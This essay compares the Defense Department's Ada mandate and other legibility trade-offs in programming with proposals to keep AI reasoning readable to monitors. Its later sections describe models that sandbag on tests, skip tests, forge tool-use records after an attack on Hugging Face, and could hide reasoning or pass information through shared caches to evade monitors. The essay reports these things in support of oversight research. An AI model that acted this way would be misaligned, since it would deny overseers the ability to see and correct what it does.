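Good Ada compilers took several years to arrive. The first ones were, in the National Research Council's words, "large, slow, unreliable, and expensive". An Ada program also needed a run-time system, extra software that managed memory and switched between tasks. That software and the compiled code were too big and too slow for some of the most demanding uses, according to GAO's *Status, Costs, and Issues Associated With Defense's Implementation of Ada* (1989). The Army was planning helicopters whose computers had to respond to a threat in under four milliseconds. Software engineers advising the Defense Department recommended assembler for the small parts of a program where timing was critical, and 44 of the 100 Ada projects that GAO examined used some assembler.

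*Ada Outperforms Assembly* (Lawlis and Elam, 1992) describes a contractor, called QRS in the paper, that sought a waiver from the rule. QRS had written a communications program in 2,000 lines of assembler, and believed that compiled Ada would be slower and take up 3.5 times as much memory. To prove this, it had one programmer rewrite about a fifth of the program in Ada. The programmer, who had written only one Ada program before, finished in 16 working hours. A compiler company then tested both versions.

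| Version | Size in words | Time in microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Assembler | 410 | 48.4 |
| First Ada version | 134 | 49.3 |
| Revised Ada version | 414 | 25.2 |

The assembler version was so much larger because its programmers had written out the body of a loop six times to avoid the overhead of looping. The tester did the same in the revised Ada version and stored three results that the program had been recalculating. QRS dropped its request for a waiver and wrote the whole program in Ada.

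The comparison somewhat favors Ada. The assembler version was a translation of code for an older chip, and it did not include the three stored results. The tester also switched off all of Ada's run-time error checks, so the fast version lacked some of the protection that the department wanted. No Ada compiler existed for the original chip, so QRS had to move to a chip that used ten times as much power and added just over $1,000 to the cost of each unit.

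Coding the program took about 150 hours in Ada and 600 in assembler. At an assumed $50 an hour, the 450 hours saved would be worth $22,500, enough to cover the extra hardware cost of about 22 units. If QRS sold more units than that, Ada would save money only if it also made the program cheaper to maintain. Lawlis and Elam expected it to, because heavily tuned assembler can become almost unreadable.

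### Waivers that few projects requested

Contractors and project managers could apply for a waiver, and most of those who did got one. Between 1984 and 1987 the Air Force approved all five requests it received, and the Army approved four of its ten. The Navy received 43 requests between 1985 and 1987, and by July 1988 it had approved 23 and refused two.

The National Research Council learned of only 31 waivers between 1992 and its review in 1996. Yet in 1994 just a third of the department's mission-critical code in conventional high-level languages was in Ada. Another 22 per cent was in C, which had never been on the approved list. Some of this code was older than the rule, but the committee concluded that many projects had ignored the waiver process or manipulated it. Other managers feared that requesting a waiver would reflect badly on them, so they used Ada where it wasn't worth the cost.

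Enforcement was weak. Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996) says that no Pentagon official had cracked down on developers who skipped the waiver. Very senior officials decided on waiver requests, and they lacked the expertise to assess as many as full compliance would have produced. The department also did not have a complete list of the projects that used Ada. It gave GAO a list of 123 in October 1987, and 75 more had turned up by the following March.

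### Fewer defects, uncertain savings

The National Research Council collected what evidence it could find on whether Ada had improved software. These are the defects per 1,000 lines of code:

| Type of software | Ada | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Compilers and programming tools | 0.10 | C 0.68 |
| NASA flight dynamics | 2.1 | FORTRAN 4.8 |
| Embedded weapon systems | 0.3 | C 0.8, C++ 0.6 |
| Military information systems | 3.0 | C 6.0, C++ 4.0 |

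The top row is some of the best evidence, because it comes from a single project with more than a million lines in each language and a stable, experienced staff. Ada took about 16 per cent more lines per feature than C, but each feature had about a sixth as many defects and cost 27 per cent less. The two military rows are based on data that outsiders could not examine.

Other evidence was less favourable to Ada. In a set of telecommunications projects, C++ had slightly fewer defects than Ada. Boeing used Ada for most of the new software on its 777 airliner and found no correlation between a system's language and the number of problems it had. The NASA study and the study of programming tools both concluded that language mattered less than things like design, testing and how a team worked.

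The committee judged that Ada led to more reliable software, but that the evidence on cost was too weak to rely on by itself. Two firms that sold Ada products had representatives on the committee, though the committee openly acknowledged that the data were poor. GAO had complained in 1989 that the department had no projects designed to measure Ada's long-term savings. Eight years later, the department was still not collecting consistent figures.

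### Why the rule ended and where Ada lasted

By 1996 Ada compilers were about as good as those for other languages. The main problem now was that the rest of the software industry had grown enormously and used languages other than Ada. Only about 2 per cent of applications in the United States were written in Ada. The committee looked at more than 1,000 mentions of languages and tools in newspaper job advertisements. Fewer than 3 per cent were of Ada, while C and C++ each had over 23 per cent. Engineers worried that working in Ada would limit their careers.

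Companies that sold databases, networking software and graphical interfaces usually made them work with C first. Versions that Ada programs could use might come months or years later and cost more. Some projects went without useful tools for building screens and menus because the tools did not generate Ada code. The rule also exempted off-the-shelf software, so it covered less as the department bought more software ready-made.

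The National Research Council recommended keeping the Ada requirement for weapons and other combat software and dropping it for everything else. It also told the department to spend about $15 million a year on Ada's compilers, tools and training, or abandon the requirement altogether. In April 1997 the official who had requested the review ended the requirement for all software. Paige (1997), in *Use of the Ada Programming Language*, told the armed services to choose languages on engineering grounds, considering cost over a system's whole life. They were to consider Ada but didn't need a waiver to choose another language. Keller, a trade journalist, reported that a vice president of one Ada supplier thought the change might even help the language, because many engineers disliked it for being compulsory.

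In 1996 the department had about 50 million lines of Ada in its mission-critical systems. Outside the department, Ada had users in aviation, industrial process control and medical instruments, where a fault can kill people. Boeing had chosen it in 1985 without any order from the Pentagon, and its suppliers wrote 70 per cent of the code they developed for the 777 in Ada. NASA's space station programme and several air traffic control organisations used it too. These customers would suffer directly if the software failed, so they had their own reasons to accept a stricter language.

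### What the AI proposals would require

The developers' own industry body has made the mildest of the proposals for AI. The Frontier Model Forum's brief of January 2026 recommends four norms:

- Developers should create tests of monitorability and publish the results for their models.
- All else equal, they should not train chains of thought to "look nice".
- All else equal, they should prefer designs that need written text for long chains of reasoning, until researchers can read a model's internal numbers about as well.
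- They should use monitorability scores when they choose algorithms, data and designs, and might forgo a small gain in capability that would make the reasoning much less legible.

All else is seldom equal in a competitive market. Loops, for example, attract developers because they save memory or training compute. The brief also allows other considerations to override the norms. One is process supervision, which rewards a model for good steps as well as good answers. It might make models safer, but it may involve training the chain of thought. The Forum offers no way to check compliance beyond the scores developers publish about themselves.

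Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose matching the remedy to the size of the monitorability tax. They compare what legibility costs a developer with what it is worth to society. If the tax is small, a voluntary agreement between companies may be enough. A larger one might call for national regulation or an international agreement. They sketch ways to verify compliance with each, and want governments to start building the capacity to verify before they know which remedy they will need. They also recommend research on monitoring opaque designs, in case efforts to preserve readable ones fail.

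A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked developers for information rather than restraint. Each company would report its models' opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation they can do without writing anything down. The reports would cover products and internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Redwood wants to include prototypes partly because a company can abandon a design more easily at that stage.

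Redwood suggests stating a model's depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, with both calculated by the same method. Outsiders would learn more from this than from OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-4, whose depth is secret. If OpenAI instead reported that Astra was, say, three times as deep as Nanbeige4.2-3B, whose 44 block steps per token anyone can count, outsiders would know roughly how deep Astra was. OpenAI could still keep secret whether that depth came from loops or from extra layers.

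Redwood also asks companies to publish a policy that lists the designs they think could hide reasoning, the evidence that would reassure them, and how they would trade performance against monitorability. The companies would reveal roughly how much of their research effort goes into such designs. About every six months, outside experts would see the companies' unredacted test results and run their own tests.

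*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, asks developers to report four indicators: the naturalness and faithfulness of the chain of thought, and detection and uplift, which describe how well monitoring works. In OpenAI's early trial on coding tasks, the uplift from reading the chain of thought was 35 percentage points. Developers would also give outsiders access to chains of thought. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them disclosed all four indicators, but each had been reported by at least one of them. Companies can evidently produce these figures, so the gaps are mostly a matter of choice or priority.

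### Ban a design or require a result

Disclosure would show whether models were becoming harder to monitor, but wouldn't oblige anyone to stop. Supporters of a firmer commitment disagree about what it should say. In the online debate *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, one side wants every model to pass a test, and the other wants to rule out certain designs. (Neuralese is a nickname for reasoning in internal numbers instead of words.)

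In rough outline, the test would give a model an ordinary job, such as repairing a program, and a secret harmful one, such as copying a password. A monitor of similar ability would watch it with the tools the company uses in practice. The testers would do their best to help the model succeed, because they want to know whether it could get past the monitor, not whether it would choose to. If it could, the company would not be allowed to use the model, even internally. The company would have to improve its monitoring or go back to a more readable design.

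This rule doesn't favour any particular method. If researchers learned to read a model's internal numbers well enough, a company could use an opaque design and still pass. The test would also catch models that had become harder to monitor for other reasons. This matters because OpenAI's researchers attribute the decline more to better pretraining than to loops, and a ban on designs would not affect pretraining.

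Supporters of a ban doubt that companies would obey the test. The result depends on how hard the testers push the model, and nobody has settled how hard is fair. By the time the company gets the result, it has a finished model, staff who have worked on it for months, and customers waiting. One participant expected that people would fight over the method every time and that the decision would always be biased towards using the model. The company would probably do a little extra training to "fix" the model's monitorability and declare the problem solved, rather than retrain it.

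The cost of a training run supports this argument. By the SMELT estimates, a developer that spends $1 billion training a model without loops could have saved $68 million to $180 million by using them. If it trains a looped model and then has to discard it, it must spend $1 billion on a replacement without loops. Keeping the promise after training therefore costs roughly 6 to 15 times as much as keeping it before, and the developer also loses months to its rivals.

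A defender of the test replied that people inside a company could more easily get a design removed from the next model once they had clear evidence that it did harm. But the evidence might come too late. Suppose an ordinary model and an opaque one can each do four minutes' worth of human work without writing anything down, and each new generation increases that time by half for the ordinary design and doubles it for the opaque one. In the second generation, the times would be six and eight minutes, a gap that testers could easily attribute to chance. By the fourth, they would be 13.5 and 32 minutes, and the company would have built three more models on the opaque design.

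Tests also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone has thought of. A model might pass every sabotage test even if its written reasoning no longer revealed unexpected misbehaviour, such as the test-skipping trick that OpenAI's monitor found.

A ban would have to define what it prohibits, however, and one participant thought "neuralese" was too vague for a binding rule. Another said a rule could define unlimited serial depth exactly, and so could ban designs that carry internal reasoning forward from token to token without limit. But that would permit models that loop two or four times, which are what companies have actually built. To restrict those, the rule would need a maximum depth, and nobody has good evidence for where to set it.

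The two approaches could work together, as the ban's supporters suggested. A limit on depth would settle the most expensive decision before training, and a test afterwards would catch losses that the design didn't cause. The combination looks stronger than either rule alone, but it would be the hardest to agree on.

### Antitrust law

American companies that made such an agreement might be breaking the law. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines the harder case of an agreement to pause the development of new models. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the good and bad effects of most such agreements, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output, which a joint pause could closely resemble.

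Even a court that weighed the effects might not accept safety as a defence. An association of engineers once banned its members from bidding competitively, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A company that lost a case could owe three times the damage it had caused, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government did not.

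An agreement to avoid opaque designs would probably carry less legal risk than a pause. The companies could still release as many models as they liked, so a court would have less reason to call the agreement a limit on output. But if readable models cost more to run, the court could still treat it as an agreement among competitors to sell a more expensive product.

Felstead finds that the risk depends on how firmly companies bind themselves. A company that acts alone runs little risk because it makes no agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend than a formal pact. But the features that would make a pact effective, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties, are also the best evidence that an illegal agreement exists.

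The disclosures that Redwood and the ICML paper propose should therefore be among the safer options, since each company can publish its own figures. A law would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. The Ada rule avoided it because contractors were meeting a customer's terms and did not need to agree on anything with each other. US antitrust agencies have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents have asked them to protect joint work on AI safety.

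### Checking who complies

The earlier example of five developers shows how much enforcement a rule might need. A developer that dropped legibility gained 6, whatever the others did. To make cheating unprofitable, the penalty has to be more than 12 if an auditor catches half of all breaches, and more than 24 if the auditor catches a quarter. Anyone could check compliance with the Pentagon's rule by looking at the source code, but projects that ignored the rule seem to have faced no penalty.

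An AI model's design is harder to inspect. Redwood thinks auditors could verify a company's figures without seeing the design, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. That might work for something as basic as the number of loops, which many engineers would know. But copies of a model could pass information to each other without words by sharing parts of their KV caches, the stored results of earlier computation. This might add very little depth, so Redwood wants companies to disclose how their AI agents communicate as well.

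Checking a result is hard in a different way, because a model may do badly on purpose. Astra could do this without the monitors reliably noticing. If a model hides its ability to evade a monitor, the company passes the test. Redwood therefore recommends trying progressively harder to bring out the ability. Testers would first ask the model to complete the harmful task unnoticed, then improve the wording of the request, and then train the model to succeed.

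### Developers outside the agreement

In the same example, one holdout would cut the gain for each of the other four developers from 6 to 3 (4, plus 9 from the other three participants, minus 10). With two holdouts, the remaining three developers would gain nothing, and with three holdouts, the remaining two would each lose 3. An agreement could therefore survive one holdout, but not several. The example leaves out customers who might switch to a cheaper outsider, which would make holdouts more damaging.

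The developers most likely to fall outside such a rule are those in other countries and those that publish their weights. Anyone can already download the looped models from Nanbeige and ByteDance, and a US law that bound only American developers would not change that. Anthropic has said it would join a verified pause, but it also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. A legibility rule that reduced performance could have the same effect. If the rule ruled out only loops, a leading company with much more money might make up the difference by spending more, but it would be much harder to make up for giving up better pretraining.

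The department's experience with Ada suggests that outsiders can also weaken a rule without competing directly. Commercial programmers, who were not trying to win weapons contracts, built so many tools for C and C++ that staying with Ada became a growing disadvantage. If most of the world's AI researchers worked on opaque designs, the best new methods might likewise no longer suit the models of companies that had promised to avoid those designs.

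### Commitments so far

None of the four proposals is binding. OpenAI promises in Astra's system card to limit further losses of monitoring, but the promise is voluntary and leaves the limit undefined. Felstead called legislation the cleanest way to permit a joint pause, but in June 2026 saw no sign that Congress was about to act. In November, after AI agents had broken into several companies' systems over the summer, the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) were still arguing in *Suspicious Minds* that developers must not accept less scrutiny in exchange for greater capability.

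## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The table sets the programming cases beside the AI ones. The size of the cost explains surprisingly little about who paid it.

| Case | Cost of the legible choice | What it bought | Who gained most | Paid? | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRAN, 1957 | Little running time; 18 person-years for IBM | Much cheaper programming | The centres that used it | Yes | Compiled code almost as fast as hand-written code |
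| COBOL, 1960s | Five times as much machine code at first | Cheaper programming, easier handovers | The firms that used it | Yes | Better compilers, too few programmers |
| Multics, 1960s | Code about two times worse | Quick redesigns | The project itself | Yes | The supervisor used little of the machine's time |
| Unix in C, 1973 | About a third more memory | Easier changes | Its own programmers | Yes | They had to maintain it |
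| Codecs, ciphers, GPU kernels | Large, but in a small part of the program | Routines that people can follow | Whoever maintains them | No | The code runs constantly |
| Bounds checks in C++ | 0.3% at Google | Fewer crashes and break-ins | Google and its users | After decades | Cheap checks, many bugs found |
| Frame pointers in Linux | 1–2% in most programs | Profiles that reveal slow code | Large companies, then other users | Dropped, then restored | Large companies' results, then a default |
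| Ada, 1983–97 | Slow early compilers, fewer tools | Fewer defects | The Defense Department | In part | Weak enforcement, a far bigger market for C |
| Written reasoning, from 2022 | More tokens | Better answers and a readable record | Developers and customers | Yes | The better answers |
| Doing without loops | 7–22% more training compute | Less unwritten reasoning | Largely the public | Undecided | Nothing yet |
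| Models with readable circuits | 100–1,000 times the compute | Circuits that people can trace | Researchers | Only in small experiments | The cost |

The Multics team accepted compiled code twice as bad as hand-written code, while most companies that sold C++ programs went without checks that later slowed Google's software by 0.3 per cent. One difference is that the Multics programmers had to use the system they built, whereas the software companies could leave their customers to bear much of the harm from a break-in.

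The table probably overstates how willing people were to accept slower programs in exchange for readability, because readable systems that ran too slowly found few users and left few records. Backus thought in 1981 that programmers would already have had far more powerful languages if anyone had found a way to run them efficiently.

AI developers' circumstances differ from those of the programmers in several ways that bear on the comparison.

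### Source code and chains of thought

A compiler has to preserve the meaning of its source, so the object program must give the result the source specifies for every input, even if it computes that result differently. The FORTRAN team could hardly recognise the object code its compiler produced, but an engineer who had read only the source still knew what the program would calculate. If the program calculated something else, the compiler had a fault and IBM had to fix it.

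A chain of thought has no such guarantee. The model works out its answer from the question, the text it has written and many internal numbers, so the text need not explain the answer. Korbak and colleagues call chains of thought incomplete and warn that one can look harmless if the harmful reasoning happens in the internal numbers.

A chain of thought is somewhere between source code and a comment. A compiler ignores comments, so a comment can be wrong without affecting the program. A model's chain of thought becomes part of its input, so it can affect what the model does next, but nothing ensures that the text includes everything that determines the output.

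Researchers can test how far a model relies on its written reasoning by editing that reasoning. Suppose a model is adding up bills, writes a subtotal of 340, and then gives a total of 357. A tester changes the subtotal to 350 and lets the model continue. If the new total is 367, the model used the written figure. If it is still 357, the model may have done the sum internally, or it may have detected the error and corrected it. Redwood Research suggests another test, which starts from real cases of misbehaviour and looks for the largest reasoning steps the model did not write down. Compiler writers also relied on tests, but they usually knew the correct output.

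A model's written reasoning is most reliable when the task is too long for the model to do without it. OpenAI's monitor caught Astra every time it tried to solve long maths problems in secret, and OpenAI had seen no evidence that the model hid its reasoning in ordinary-looking text. The written reasoning is less reliable for detecting misconduct that takes little reasoning.

So a developer can't treat a chain of thought as source code and ignore everything underneath, as FORTRAN's users eventually did. But bounds checks and frame pointers don't fully describe a program either. A bounds check catches one kind of error, and the profiles that frame pointers help produce are only samples. Companies accepted some slowdown for both because they helped find real faults, though seldom more than about 2 per cent. They are therefore a better guide to AI monitoring than FORTRAN is.

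### Who keeps the benefit

A computing centre that adopted FORTRAN cut its own bills, whereas an AI developer that keeps its models' reasoning readable bears the full loss in performance but gets only part of the benefit.

Suppose readable reasoning costs a developer $50 million a year and halves the yearly chance of a serious incident, from 4 per cent to 2. An incident would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. Readable reasoning then saves the developer an average of $20 million a year, less than it costs, although the total saving, including the developer's, is $200 million. If courts made the developer pay for $1.5 billion of others' losses, its own saving would rise to $50 million and just cover the cost. In this invented example, a law could change the decision by moving only a sixth of the outside harm onto the developer.

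The developer's own benefit may also be larger than in this example. According to Kahn, OpenAI said after its models attacked Hugging Face that it was investing significant resources in monitoring chains of thought as the models write them. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, concludes from Pachocki's essay that this kind of monitoring is the company's main bet for safety. OpenAI also uses its models for its own coding, so it would itself be harmed if one of them sabotaged that work. Google was in much the same position, since the crashes that its bounds checks prevented would have been its own.

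Developers that publish their models' weights are more like the companies that sold unchecked C++ programs, because much of the harm from a bad model would fall on people the developers never deal with.

A developer could try to increase its private benefit by letting customers read the full chain of thought and report problems. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend this, because legal and reputational pressure might then lead developers to train the text to look safe.

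### Fast enough or fastest

Most software only has to be fast enough. A payroll program that finishes overnight gains little by finishing an hour earlier. Even Backus, who built compilers, misjudged this when he wrote in 1958 that business data processing needed compiled programs to run at nearly full speed much more than scientific computing did. Within a few years businesses were adopting COBOL, whose early compilers produced programs that ran far below full speed.

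Buyers compare the leading AI models directly with one another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from a website where people vote between two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503 points, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. The ratings work like those in chess, so Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means voters would prefer its answer about 53 per cent of the time. A developer could fall from first to fourth by giving up so little ability that most users would barely notice.

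Users who barely notice a difference between models have little reason to switch. The *AI Index* says that this convergence in performance is shifting competition towards cost, reliability and performance in particular fields. Readable reasoning should help a developer make its model more reliable, but it makes competing on cost harder. Many customers also do routine work that a smaller model handles well, and for them a model can be good enough, just as compiled code was for payroll programs.

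Programmers also competed on speed, and legibility suffered when they did. In 2004, for example, GCC's developers dropped frame pointers, partly to beat Intel's compiler. A company that markets its AI models by their ranking is more like the GCC project than like a firm choosing COBOL.

### Falling prices and a constant handicap

One reason for optimism is that AI is getting cheaper very quickly, so a tax that looks heavy today might soon be trivial. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks. The cost fell about 13-fold a year. If legibility multiplies the cost by *k*, the legible system reaches today's price for the illegible one after

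```
months = 12 × log(k) / log(13)
```

If legibility doubles the cost of running a system, about three months of falling costs would offset the increase. A tenfold increase would take about eleven months to offset. The repair to shortened reasoning added about 13 per cent to the tokens, which would take about 17 days to offset.

Falling costs can offset the added cost of legibility sooner when an ability is new. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If legibility doubled costs, those rates would make up the difference in about two months at the frontier and in more than five months for an older ability. Roodman and Bye also suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. While the premium lasts, a developer could cover the extra cost of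 legibility from its profits without raising its price.

But rivals' costs fall as well. Suppose a legible system costs $2 per task and an equally good illegible one costs $1.

| | Legible | Illegible | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $2.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 2 |
| After about three months | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 | 2 |
| After a year | $0.15 | $0.08 | $0.08 | 2 |

The legible system gets cheaper in every row but still costs twice as much as its rival. Whether customers care depends on how much they buy. A customer who spends $1 million this year on the illegible system can get the same work next year for about $77,000, or $154,000 with the legible system, and may not mind the difference. But a customer who uses the lower price to buy 13 times as much work will again have to choose between paying $1 million and $2 million.

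General Motors behaved like the second customer when programming became cheaper. Ryckman estimated that FORTRAN at least tripled the rate at which the computer's workload grew. AI customers seem to be doing the same. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price buyers pay for a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price of each token fell.

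Zhu also found a much slower fall in prices than Roodman and Bye did. In a panel of 3,208 models from 86 providers, the price for a given level of ability roughly halved in a year. At that rate, falling prices would offset a twofold tax in about 11 months and a tenfold tax in more than three years. Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach a score, while Zhu's index covers prices across the market, which may explain much of the gap. The measured rate also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one maths benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another.

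The handicap could also grow, because some of the fall in costs may come from changes that also make models harder to read, such as shorter chains of thought. Loops are one of the newer designs, and Kahn describes another, Prefix Sliding, which keeps the prompt and the last several thousand tokens of reasoning but discards many of those in between. A developer that rejected such methods would miss part of the fall in costs. If its costs fell tenfold a year while its rivals' fell 13-fold, a twofold handicap would grow to 2.6-fold after one year and 4.4-fold after three.

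### Cheap programming, expensive checking

The comparison looks weak on labour savings. Firms accepted slower compiled programs mainly because programmers were expensive. AI models now write code cheaply, and AI monitors do most of the reading of chains of thought, so legible reasoning saves a developer far less labour than FORTRAN saved a computing centre.

But checking still takes people's time. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article commented that the cost of finished work includes retries, checks and the person who signs it off, and expected this cost to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. If the reader is right, the economics could come to resemble those of 1954, when Backus expected programmers to take up a growing share of the budget as computers got cheaper.

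Suppose a job costs a customer 100, with 40 for the AI model and 60 for people who check its work. A more legible model halves the checking but costs *k* times as much to run. The total is then 30 + 40*k*, and the customer breaks even when *k* is 1.75. A year later, the price of running either model has fallen 13-fold and wages haven't changed. The less legible model now costs about 3 for the same job, and the total with checking is 63. The total with the more legible model is 30 + 3*k*, so the customer breaks even when *k* is about 11.

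A constant performance penalty can therefore become easier to accept if legibility saves people's time and that time stays expensive. The example assumes that the customer doesn't spend the savings on more AI work for each job. It also assumes that legibility halves the checking, which nobody has measured for a leading model. AI systems may also take over much of the checking.

The customer in this example also needs a legible answer more than a legible chain of thought. If the model reasoned in internal numbers and then wrote a clear explanation, the customer could get the whole saving while the developer's monitor had less to read. FORTRAN's users could not separate the explanation from the computation so easily, because the program they ran was the readable one they had written.

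### Keeping the opaque part small

Programmers could use assembler for the part of a program that took the most running time and leave the rest readable. FORTRAN II made this fairly easy. A program could call a routine by name and pass it data, and Backus noted that it made no difference whether FORTRAN had produced the routine or someone had written it in machine language. The programmer could later replace the fast version with a readable one without changing the rest of the program.

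A model with loops has no such separate routine. It uses the looped layers for every token, both when it is adding up a bill and when it is deciding whether to disobey an instruction. There is also no readable version of the same step to test the looped layers against, whereas FFmpeg's assembler has one.

A developer could instead limit how much the model can work out between words. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) formally defined this quantity in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Choosing the limit is harder. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes experiments on open-weight models in which about 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of task a model could do without writing anything down. At that rate, doubling the layers would make the tasks about six times as long. The essay says that the experiments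 had several confounding factors and that loops would probably add less than extra layers. It also cites a rough estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors in a test of secret sabotage.

A limit on computational depth for each token might not hold for a whole answer if the model's passes shared stored results. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* warns that the visible tokens could then be meaningless filler.

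A model might also need only a little hidden reasoning to gain more. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research points out that the models in the Hugging Face attack forged records of the tools they had used. The essay on Astra argues that, between one word and the next, a model would only need to find a way to forge such records, not plan its whole escape. It could then use the forgeries to do more thinking that no monitor reads.

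Hand-written code could damage the rest of a program too. An assembler routine can overwrite any memory the program can reach, and Corbató found that many of the remaining bugs in Multics came from mismatches between separately compiled parts. But programmers could look at the few lines on either side of the boundary between parts, whereas the boundary in a looped model is a list of thousands of numbers.

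Reversing the decision is also harder. Fedora restored frame pointers by changing a setting and recompiling its programs, whereas a developer that wants to remove loops may have to train a new model. Developers train new models often, and each one is a chance to remove the loops. But frame pointers stayed off for almost twenty years, even though restoring them was technically easy, because few people pressed for it. Adding loops could be much easier than removing them if Astra's number of loops is only a setting.

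Commercial pressure might not push the number of loops very high. According to the essay on Astra, the number has fallen as looped models have grown, from an average of 32 in a 3.5-billion-parameter model to four in a later model and two in a 20-billion-parameter model. If a few loops are most efficient, developers would stop there without a rule requiring it. However, an AI model compiled most of this evidence, the essay's author had not read most of the papers, and none of the papers tested a model of Astra's class.

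Developers could use an opaque model much as programmers use assembler for hot spots, by confining it to certain jobs. Amazon could safely use assembler routines that few people can read because trusted software had checked proofs that the routines compute the right results. An opaque model could likewise be used to speed up a routine whose output a program can verify. Nobody has a comparable check for an agent that spends a day working across a company's systems.
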